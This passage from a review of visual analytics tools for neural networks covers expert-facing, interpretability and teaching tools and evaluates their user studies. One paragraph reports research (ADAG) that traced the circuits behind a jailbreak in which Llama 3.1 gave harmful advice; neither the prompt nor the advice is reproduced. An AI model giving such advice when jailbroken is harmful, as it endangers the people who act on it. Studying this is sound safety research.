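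Kwon and colleagues therefore now see the full version as a tool for researchers who want to explore records, and suggest a much simpler version for clinicians that highlights only important or unusual events. Doctors are the first group they name among the intended users, but the tool they built suits medical researchers better. Neither group had tested the tool in practice. Kwon and colleagues say nobody had yet studied whether its features help users solve problems, and they left a long-term study with health care professionals for later.

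### Correcting a network with examples

An expert who disagrees with a network usually has to explain the problem to a developer, who then decides what to change. *ProtoSteer* (2019) is meant to let experts make such corrections themselves. It works with a network called ProSeNet, which bases its answer on how similar a new sequence of events is to each of a small set of typical sequences from the training data, called prototypes.

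Suppose a network diagnoses trucks by comparing their fault logs with prototype logs. One prototype begins with low voltage and ends with a stalled engine, and it counts towards "battery" with a weight of 2. Another counts towards "sensor" with a weight of 3. A new log has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.2 to the second, so "battery" gets a score of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and "sensor" gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. These scores convert to probabilities of about 77% for the battery and 23% for the sensor.

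A mechanic can follow this without knowing how neural networks work. She may recognise that the first prototype contains an irrelevant event, such as a door warning, or that two prototypes describe the same fault. In ProtoSteer, she can delete a prototype, edit it or search the data for a better one. The tool then trains the network further with the revised prototypes and shows which logs now belong to each. She can undo the change if she doesn't like the result.

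Domain experts took part in case studies and interviews on judging the sentiment of texts and diagnosing vehicles from fault logs. With their help, the networks' prototypes became more concise, which made the networks easier to understand but left their accuracy about the same. Being easier to understand can still be worthwhile if someone has to justify each diagnosis to a customer.

With ProtoSteer, an expert chooses the prototypes, but the network still learns how to measure similarity. If it rates two logs as similar because of an event that she thinks is trivial, she can only try other prototypes and hope that further training helps. ProtoSteer also works only on networks that have prototypes built into their design. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) notes that the computation needed to train ProSeNet grows with the square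 of the sequence length, so a log with 1,000 events would take about 100 times as much computation as one with 100.

The same review describes an experiment in which people without training in machine learning helped choose prototypes. They saw a sequence, such as a sentence, alongside the prototype that the network scored as most similar and some random alternatives, and picked the one they found most similar. If enough of them chose an alternative, the researchers changed the prototype. This works for everyday sentences, but for truck faults or proteins the participants would have to be experts.

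### Letting experts change the training data

Recent studies of professionals using visual tools on deep networks are hard to find. The closest work concerns prediction models for health care, which need not be deep networks. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes a system that lets experts correct a model by changing its training data. A dashboard explains the model's predictions, and the expert can then change the data by hand or choose automated corrections. The system then updates the model and the explanations.

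For example, a nurse might notice that a model treats a blood pressure of zero as extremely low. She knows that staff on her ward enter zero when they haven't taken a reading. She can remove these values and see how the predictions change, without having to understand the model. With a similar tool, the ranger whose network failed on night photographs could add pictures herself instead of only reporting the problem.

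*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) calls this approach "data-centric steering" and argues that health care experts are particularly good at finding biases and gaps in medical records. The nurse who knows her ward, for example, can explain why a reading is zero, which a developer couldn't learn from the numbers alone. But an expert may also remove unusual patients whose data are correct, and the model would then do worse on similar patients. The expert would need to see how her changes affect different groups of patients, much as practitioners do in LIT.

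This approach works with many kinds of model because it doesn't examine their internals. For the same reason, studies of it can't settle whether doctors benefit from seeing a deep network's attention weights or activations. Whether explanations make doctors trust a model more is a separate question.

### Why tools for domain experts are hard to transfer

The five tools differ greatly in how much work it takes to use them on a new problem:

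| Tool | Main work for a new problem |
|---|---|
| ActiVis | Add three function calls to the training code |
| LIT | Write a short script that loads the model and the data |
| LSTMVis | Export the activations and, if available, annotations |
| RetainVis | Prepare the records, train a special network, and adapt the displays with experts |
| ProtoSteer | Train a network with built-in prototypes and find experts to judge them |

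The first three need little adaptation because their displays show things that many networks have in common, such as activations, labels and accuracy. LIT checks what a model can provide and shows only the matching displays, such as a projection if the model provides embeddings. Users have to interpret the displays themselves, which is not very difficult for practitioners who know their data and something about networks.

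Doctors need displays in terms of visits, drugs and diagnoses. To provide them, Kwon and colleagues first made the data manageable by sorting the diagnoses into 268 groups, keeping the 500 most common of more than 7,000 treatment codes, and reducing 3,800 prescription codes to 632. They also had to change the network, because an earlier design could calculate how much each code contributed but lacked a good way to use the time between visits and to let users adjust the scores.

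Teams elsewhere would have to repeat much of this work. In the Korean data, an influential code for one group of 230 patients was a diagnosis from a traditional system that divides people into four constitutional types. A hospital in another country probably has no such code, and its doctors would not know how to interpret it. A team there would have to prepare its own records, retrain the network and ask its own doctors whether the results make sense.

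A design that works for one medical prediction can fail on another, even for the same patients. When Kwon and colleagues used the earlier design to predict the main illness at a patient's next visit, it did no better than a rule that names the patient's most frequent illness so far. A tool that explained those predictions would have wasted a doctor's time. The team concluded that each medical task needs its own careful preparation.

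Building a tool for domain experts also takes up the experts' time. A general tool can collect comments online from anyone who tries it, as LSTMVis did. RetainVis needed medical experts to join weekly discussions, and the finished tool covers two predictions, heart failure and cataract. An engineering team can use a tool like ActiVis for all the networks on its platform, but a hospital would have to justify a similar effort for one or two diagnoses.

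ProtoSteer suggests that some of this effort is avoidable. It applies the same approach to texts and vehicle faults, because both are sequences and people can compare examples in either field. How well a tool transfers may therefore depend more on the form of the data than on the user's profession. A tool for short event logs from trucks could plausibly work for factory machines too, but it would be of little use to a radiologist, whose data are images.

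## Researchers who study the inner workings of language models

Interpretability researchers also work with networks that other people trained, usually to learn how a language model computes its output rather than to diagnose a patient or fix a product. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. The surveys from 2018 to 2023 hardly distinguish these researchers from developers.

Concern about AI safety motivates many of these studies, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers hope that understanding a model's internal workings will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour. The work also appeals to them scientifically, because they can observe and change a network's internal states far more easily than those of a brain. Many of these researchers work outside universities. The overview *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,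 Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research as well as MIT and Harvard.

### Features, circuits and predictions by layer

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give a likely reason: a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature:

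z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the layer's activation vector, z is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from z. The autoencoder learns the weights W and the constants b, and f usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space. If the word "duckling" activates a duck feature at 3 and a yellow feature at 1, then x̂ is three times the duck direction plus the yellow direction, plus a constant.

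A circuit is a graph that shows how features work together. It runs from the words of a prompt, through the features that affected the answer, to the model's next word. Each line has a weight for the direct effect of one feature on another. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a circuit might connect "Dallas" to a Texas feature, and then connect that feature and a feature for capitals to "Austin".

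Researchers also look at intermediate predictions. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, and the model predicts the next word from the final vector. Researchers use the logit lens to decode the vector after an earlier layer in the same way, which shows the word the model would predict if it stopped there.

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) displays these predictions in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each word or piece of a word. Darker cells mean higher probabilities. In one example, the researchers asked a version of Mistral 7B to reverse the number 13843234. The model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position of the first wrong digit, the correct 8 appeared in the output of one component in the fourth-last layer but did not reach the final prediction. The researchers then inserted the vector for "8" at an internal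 layer, and the model wrote 432348313, the correct number with an extra 3 at the end.

Brunello and colleagues think the model computed the right digit but failed to pass it on. The edit only weakly supports this, since inserting an 8 so close to the output would probably produce an 8 whatever caused the error.

### From a concept to a feature

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz*, a visual analytics tool for researchers who want to find the features that represent a particular concept. They demonstrate it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. The features have short labels from Neuronpedia, an online collection of feature data. A language model wrote these labels after reading texts that strongly activate each feature.

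In the first of two demonstrations, an expert types "plant". The tool suggests a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". More labels match this version, so she accepts it.

ConceptViz then ranks the layers. It turns the query and every label into vectors and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels are most similar to the query. For each list, it ranks the layers by how many features they contribute, then averages each layer's three ranks. The expert chooses the fourth layer, which ranks high.

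Next she sees a map of that layer's features, with similar labels close together and the best matches highlighted. She zooms in from a broad scientific region to an environmental one and selects feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics".

She now has to check whether the label is right. ConceptViz lists the words that the feature makes more likely, such as "plants" and "planted". It also ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its label, and plots the two rankings in a chart. If the label is good, the rankings roughly agree. One text activates the feature strongly but isn't very similar to the label. She opens it and finds that "plant" there means a factory. The feature apparently responds to the word itself, not only to vegetation.

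Finally, she tests the feature by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

She gives the model the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden. The continuations mention more plants when the strength is positive, and shift towards the environment in general and people's feelings when it is negative.

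This is a fairly easy test, because a sentence about a garden tends to lead to plants anyway. A sentence about traffic would have been a harder test. The expert could also have tried a sentence about industry, to see whether the feature produces factories as well.

In the second demonstration, an expert makes better use of the tool. He finds a feature for superheroes and a second feature nearby on the map that also responds to names like Superman and Batman. He tests the second feature with his own examples. It responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so he concludes that it represents characters from entertainment franchises.

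### What the user study measured

Li and colleagues based the tool on six tasks, from wording the query to steering the output. They derived these tasks by reviewing the literature and exploring existing tools, and they report no interviews with interpretability researchers at this stage.

The user study had 12 participants, all computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. Only three had experience in explainability research. Each participant spent 20 minutes in training, 20 looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", 20 exploring a concept of their choice, and 20 on a questionnaire and an interview. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "easy to learn" to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again.

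These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz. Li and colleagues do not report how many found a suitable feature for negative emotions, and they did not compare the tool with Neuronpedia or with code. They acknowledge that guided tasks may not reflect the complexity of real research. Because only three participants came from the field, the study provides little evidence of what experienced interpretability researchers would do with the tool.

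### Neuronpedia and circuit graphs

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It began as a game in which people explained what parts of a model respond to. Neuronpedia reported in 2025 that users had submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The team dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question.

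Researchers now use Neuronpedia mainly to look up, test and share features. Every feature has a page that shows the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and visitors can test the feature on their own text. Each page has a permanent link, so researchers can send colleagues to a specific feature. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site also hosts new methods from research groups so that others can try them without setting anything up. One recent addition translates a model's activations into plain English.

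Since 2025, visitors have also been able to generate circuit graphs with a library Anthropic released. They type a prompt and receive a graph within seconds. The full graph is too dense to read, so the software first removes the parts with little influence. As Hanna and colleagues describe, visitors can click on a feature to see its example texts and strongest connections. They can pin the important features and group those with similar functions into a named "supernode". The link to the page stores the resulting circuit, including their notes.

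A researcher can then test her interpretation of a circuit by steering its features. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this with the Dallas prompt. When Lin suppressed the Texas supernode, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the supernode for capitals produced "Texas", and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin considers such results strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

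Neuronpedia's operators have published some usage figures. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported in June 2025 that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs and that programs had sent the site a record 100,000 requests in one day. Neither figure shows how many people use the site, since one researcher can make 50 graphs and one script can send thousands of requests. By November 2026, the site had 50 million searchable features and other vectors and 1.3 million community explanations of neurons, but the size of the collection doesn't measure the number of users either.

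### Different tasks from developers

Both ConceptViz and the circuit graphs help researchers find a feature or circuit, label it, and then validate the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar cycle of decomposition, description and validation. Researchers also need to share their findings, because a claim about a model is of little scientific use until others can check it.

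*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes targeted studies, in which researchers look for a feature that represents a chosen concept, such as plants, from open-ended ones, in which they start with the features and find out what they represent. It treats studies of circuits and studies of whether the same features and circuits occur in different models as separate kinds of work.

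Developers usually start with a fault and finish when they have repaired it. The developer who used CNNVis on his failed network, for example, could stop once it trained successfully. Lin, by contrast, changed the activations only to test a claim. He did not want the model to answer "Albany", and he left its weights unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' scheme of understanding, diagnosis and refinement, nearly all of these researchers' work would count as understanding, even though steering resembles refinement.

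Some findings could still help a developer diagnose a problem in a model and look for a fix. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds and describes circuits automatically. The researchers used it to study a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training should prevent, on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The software found groups of features responsible for the harmful advice the model gave in response.

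### Where the tools fail

Even a small model has too many features for anyone to inspect. Inspecting the 425,984 features in the ConceptViz demonstration for one minute each would take about 7,100 hours. Longer prompts also make graphs more crowded. In August 2025, Neuronpedia limited graphs for Qwen3-4B to prompts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Lin expected that much longer prompts would need several new ways to reduce clutter.

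Labels make the features searchable, but they can be wrong. Lin describes a feature that an older method labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the words that a feature makes more likely, labelled it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because the newer method also uses the tokens that come next in the example texts, and an 8 always followed the token that activated this feature most. Wrong labels are a particular problem for ConceptViz, which compares the query with the labels and not with the features' activity. A user who searches for cities could miss the first feature if it still had its old label.

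Circuit graphs are also incomplete. Hanna and colleagues explain that the features never reproduce the model's activations exactly. The graph shows the difference as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and the graph may miss important steps if much of the influence comes from these nodes. The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model drew on one word rather than another. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs with additional nodes for attention, at first for one small model.

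Each graph also covers only one prompt, and a circuit for Dallas may not hold for other cities. Researchers can check this by generating many graphs, but grouping the features by hand takes a long time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group them. The model found a supernode for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas example) for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. The step therefore seems common for this kind of question, though the result doesn't extend to other kinds.

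Conclusions can also depend on how researchers intervene in a model. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of a well-known study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Three attention heads, the components that move information between words, appeared to matter most. Replacing the output of any one of them with its output for an altered sentence lowered the score more than doing the same to any head outside the three. But when the team replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the score rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, which gives no sign that these heads are necessary. The team used fixed sets of prompts and did not test systematically whether other prompts would change the findings.

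### Visual tools and code libraries

MURANO is one of many code libraries in this field. A researcher writes a short program that lists the steps of an experiment, such as loading a model, recording activations, changing them and measuring the effect. The library passes the results of each step to the next, so she doesn't have to convert data between several other libraries.

In one demonstration, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran six sentences containing "California" through Gemma 2 2B Instruct and ranked features by how strongly they responded to that word. They picked the first candidate that clearly made "California" more likely as the next word. This search depends on the six sentences rather than on labels. Steering with the chosen feature worked poorly. At a strength of 420, two of the outputs shown contained broken or repeated word fragments, and at 2,000 all four turned into repetitions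 of "California" or "Sacramento".

The main part of this program has 13 statements, compared with 24 when written directly with an existing library. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that such counts don't measure usability, and they did not test MURANO with users. Code also lets researchers repeat an experiment on thousands of prompts and lets others run it again. A visual tool makes it easier to notice something unexpected, such as the factory among the plants.

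Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared what the tools can do. They found that MURANO directly supports all seven kinds of operation they considered, and Neuronpedia four. They found no support in Neuronpedia for activation patching, which inserts activations from one prompt into another, or for analysing attention. The finding about attention may be too strict, because Neuronpedia announced a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in June 2026, two months before the comparison.

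Visual tools and code libraries can work together. Neuronpedia, for example, has used libraries such as NNsight and circuit-tracer to run its models and graphs, and researchers can call all its functions from their own programs.

The best available evidence on what researchers prefer is *eDIF*, a pilot study by Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025). They gave 16 interpretability researchers from seven European countries access to a shared computer for about six weeks. The participants coded their experiments with NNsight and rated its ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. Many preferred it to TransformerLens, another code library, mainly because they could run large models remotely.

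The same researchers asked for visual aids, including displays like Neuronpedia's. They rated the relevance of tools that need little or no code at 4 out of 5. All who answered gave the top score to these tools' potential to help students and colleagues without technical training. But some worried that hiding the details would make results harder to understand and reproduce.

Heithoff and colleagues say that few participants gave feedback. Percentages such as 83.3% would be consistent with only six respondents, five of whom gave the same answer. The participants had applied for computing power to run experiments in code, so people who prefer to work on a website were unlikely to take part. The study did not include a visual tool for comparison. It suggests that some researchers want displays in addition to code, but it can't show which of the two they would choose.

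AI may change how researchers use visual analytics tools. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt, so researchers can have a display made for a single experiment. Patel and colleagues used language models to annotate 1,000 circuit graphs and then select interesting ones for people to review. Researchers working this way would need displays mainly to check the models' results.

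## Students and other non-experts

Students and members of the public mostly use visual analytics tools to learn how neural networks work. Because they don't need to repair a network or act on its predictions, teaching tools can use models too small or too old for other purposes. Learners typically change an input or a setting, watch the effect, and try to connect what happens in one part of the network with its output. Hohman and colleagues noted in 2018 that some tools let non-experts do this without revealing that deep learning is involved.

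### From a few neurons to a language model

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a web page for training tiny networks without writing code. Given the two coordinates (x₁ and x₂) of a point in a square, the network learns to predict which of two groups the point belongs to. The learner picks one of four artificial data sets and sets the number of layers and neurons, the learning rate (how far each training step shifts the weights) and the amount of noise in the data. Each neuron appears as a heatmap of its response to every point in the square, so the learner can see how later neurons combine the patterns of earlier ones.

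Suppose the points of one group lie within 0.5 of the centre and the other points lie further out. A network without hidden layers can only separate groups with a straight line, so it cannot separate these two however long it trains. The learner can switch on two extra inputs, x₁² and x₂². A point is exactly 0.5 from the centre when x₁² + x₂² = 0.25, so the network only has to add the new inputs and compare the sum with 0.25. For example, the sum is 0.13 for the point (0.3, 0.2), which lies inside, and 0.61 for (0.6, 0.5), which lies outside.

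Smilkov and colleagues report that onlookers gasped as a network failed to separate two interleaved spirals, and that people on Reddit competed to find settings that would work. These anecdotes show that people enjoyed the tool, but they don't show what people learned from it.

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) deals with a harder case, the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces fake data, and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. *GAN Lab* uses points on a plane instead of images, so it can show the data without projections. Learners can draw the shape that the real points form, change both networks' settings, and train one network without the other. If they train only the generator, the fake points move towards areas that the discriminator rates as real, but end up in the wrong places because the discriminator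 no longer adapts.

Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) left training out of *CNN Explainer* so that it could use real photographs. The tool runs an already trained network with four convolutional layers that sorts images into ten classes, such as pizza and koala, with 70.8% accuracy. Learners can upload a photograph and see every neuron's output as a heatmap. Clicking on a neuron animates its filters sliding across the image, and another click shows the multiplication with the actual numbers. They chose this design after interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 people who had studied convolutional networks. Many had found it hard to connect the individual operations with the network's overall structure. Another 16 students, 14 of them graduate students, then tried the tool and found it helpful and enjoyable.

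Transformer Explainer applies a similar approach to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million weights. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, made the model run in the learner's own browser. The learner types a sentence and follows it through the layers to a list of possible next tokens. She can also change how the model chooses among them. The model gives each token i a score z_i, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

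p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A learner who moves a temperature slider can see that temperature only makes the probabilities of tokens more or less even, though people often describe it as a control for creativity. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%.

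*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) animates recorded runs of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Olmo 3, on preselected examples. Learners can play, pause and step through the animations, which also cover training, but they can't run a model on their own text. Kasner and Dušek showed early versions to secondary school students at outreach events and reported generally positive feedback, but they didn't measure what the students learned.

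| Tool | Model | What the learner can change |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground (2017) | A few small layers, trained by the learner | Data, inputs, layers and training settings |
| GAN Lab (2018) | Two small networks, trained by the learner | Data, layers and training settings of both networks |
| CNN Explainer (2020) | A trained image classifier | The image |
| Transformer Explainer (2024) | GPT-2 small, already trained | The text and how the model picks the next token |
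| AnimatedLLM (2026) | Recorded runs of larger language models | The choice of example and the pace |

As the models have become larger, learners have lost control over training and later, in AnimatedLLM, over the input too. A browser can train a dozen neurons in seconds, but a language model is too large to train there, so the tool from 2017 is still better for learning what a learning rate does.

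### An advantage over a blog post and a video

In an experiment published in 2026, Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to study with a popular blog post, a popular video series or Transformer Explainer. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. Among the 90 participants included in the analysis, those who had used Transformer Explainer got 73.3% right on average, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

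The result is a little less certain than it appears from the p-values. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some for failing simple questions about the material they had studied. If these questions were harder for one kind of material, only the more attentive participants in that group would have remained.

The tool group did significantly better than the blog group on the question about temperature and the choice of tokens, which learners can try out in the tool. It did comparatively poorly on the multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. This was the only topic without its own interactive element. With one question per topic, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people learned most about the parts they could change.

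People who had watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as those who had used the tool, although they scored lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted they had forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can give people an illusion of understanding. They did not retest anyone weeks later, so it is unknown how long the tool's advantage lasts.

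More than 490,000 people have used Transformer Explainer since its release. Most did not take part in an experiment, and the figure doesn't show how many stayed long enough to learn anything.

### Reading and replacing activations

A learner who knows the parts of a transformer may still not know why a prompt led to a particular word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods from interpretability research, the logit lens and activation patching, to help learners with this. The tool sends the work to shared remote computers, so learners can use models such as a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from an ordinary browser.

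To make a prediction, a transformer multiplies the vector from its last layer by a fixed matrix W, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W h)

Softmax is the formula for p_i above with a temperature of 1. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They decode the vector at "Tower" after layer 20, and the top token is "France", with "Paris" in third place. The vector therefore contains information about Paris, but the model may not use that information for its answer.

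Activation patching tests whether it does. The procedure needs three runs of the model:

1. The model runs on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the software stores its activations.
2. It runs on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. It runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but in layer 20 the software replaces the vector at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the stored vector from "Tower". The later layers continue from there, and the model predicts "Paris".

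PatchLens displays each prompt as a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the most likely token according to the logit lens. The learner makes the replacement by dragging a cell from one grid to the other, and a third grid shows the new run.

The change from "Rome" to "Paris" shows that this one vector was enough to alter the answer for these two prompts. It doesn't show that the model stores the location only there, or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks. Researchers test many layers, positions and prompts before drawing such conclusions, but PatchLens limits learners to one replacement at a time by design. A replacement with no effect is especially confusing for beginners. A researcher would take it as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, but a learner can't easily rule out a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

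### A workshop with philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting.

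One student used the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to test whether gender stereotypes appear in the model's middle layers. Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student said it was unclear how to draw firm conclusions about general trends. One prompt can't show that the model associates women with cabin crew. Testing that would require many pairs of occupations, and prompts with the genders reversed.

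Others could ask a question and write a single prompt, but they also struggled to plan a series of prompts that would answer it. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual display for logit lens results. Many were surprised that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, since a chatbot shows only its finished reply.

Most of the students said they understood more about language models afterwards, but some, who had been the most confident beforehand, became less confident that they could explain the models. Lincroft and colleagues consider this a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test the students' knowledge.

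Several students wanted to change the model's activations as well as read them, so PatchLens includes patching. Ten philosophy students from a later year tried the first complete version. Nine filled in a standard usability questionnaire, with an average score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Lincroft and colleagues then moved more of the guidance into the tool.

### Why an inconclusive result doesn't show equality

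Lincroft and colleagues next compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer by randomly assigning adults without formal training in AI to use one of the tools. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text. The final analysis included 61 people, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer.

The PatchLens group got 7.44 questions right on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66, a difference of −1.22 questions (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that either tool is better. The result is compatible with a Transformer Explainer lead of up to 2.78 questions, or 21% of the quiz, but not with a PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question.

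If a teacher considers a difference of less than one question unimportant, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1 to show that the tools are equal in this sense. The interval extends about 1.6 questions on either side of the estimate. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so reducing it to half a question on either side would take about 600 people, nearly ten times as many. With 61 participants, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions.

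The estimate also depends on which questions and participants are included. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without this question, the difference is −0.91 out of 12. Including six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded, for reasons such as changing their answers until they qualified for the study, shrinks the difference to −0.54 out of 13. The Transformer Explainer group still comes out ahead in both cases, but it was also more interested in learning about AI from the start.

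The groups differed much more clearly in what they did. In the PatchLens group, 21 of the 32 participants wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78 such prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 participants in the Transformer Explainer group. Most prompts in the Transformer Explainer group added words to the sentence that the tool displays at the start.

Both tools accept any text, so Lincroft and colleagues conclude that learners explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. The PatchLens tutorial includes 18 example prompts, and many participants reused their structure with new content. After an example in which a prompt contradicts known facts, one participant tried "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small". But each unit of the tutorial also suggests that learners try their own prompt, and PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a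 prompt. The difference may therefore be due more to the instructions than to the logit lens or patching. The group that wrote more prompts also didn't score higher on average than the other group.

PatchLens participants rated their tool as less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer participants did, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. In a random pair with one person from each group, the PatchLens user was 38 percentage points more likely to give the lower rating than the higher one (95% interval: 12 to 61 points). Written comments may explain the difference. Only 9% of the PatchLens group complained about technical terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of the Transformer Explainer group, although more of them mentioned trouble operating the interface (about a third, compared with 10%). These percentages are rough, because the comments were short and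 the two people who categorised them often disagreed at first.

### Interactive lessons about language models and other topics

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 605 US adults in a larger online experiment. One group used an interactive web page, another read a PDF version of the same lesson, and a third received no lesson. Each lesson covered one of four topics: data sets, diversity, fairness or language models. Before and after, all participants answered questions about realistic cases, such as what could go wrong when a company uses AI to sort job applications.

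The interactive groups improved significantly on every topic except language models, but people without a lesson sometimes improved nearly as much. On the topic of data sets, the interactive group's average rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the no-lesson group's rose from 0.46 to 0.58. After adjusting for scores on the first test, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three conditions. Their conclusion that interactive lessons are effective is therefore based mainly on comparing each group's scores before and after, which can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of taking the test twice.

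All three groups did somewhat worse on the later questions about language models. In the interactive lesson, learners could hide a word in a sentence and watch a model's suggestions change as they edited the rest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues think the problem may be that such a lesson shows only inputs and outputs, not what happens in between. A simpler explanation is that the later questions were harder, since people who had no lesson also did worse. Meanwhile, the interactive group's rating of its own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

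Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to the other topics. They counted a lesson as successful if scores on its own topic and on the others did not differ significantly, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the scores were equal. Comparing the groups directly is more informative. The interactive groups did better on the other topics than people without a lesson, but not significantly better than those who had read the PDF.

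### Explanations written by another model

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, February 2026) presents ELIA, a tool that adds written explanations to three kinds of display that researchers use: heatmaps of feature attribution, a map that places a prompt near similar tasks, and circuit graphs. The displays show the workings of OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. A second model receives an image of each display along with key figures and explains them in plain language.

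Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. The students rated the displays and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right, students with moderate experience 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners.

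This result is again inconclusive, not evidence of no relationship. With only 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to a strong positive one. The questions were also so easy for this group that novices missed fewer than one in nine on average, which left experts almost no room to do better. Nobody used the displays without the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

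The students often relied on the person running the session for context, and many felt overwhelmed by the main circuit graph. They found the heatmaps confusing but liked the map of tasks.

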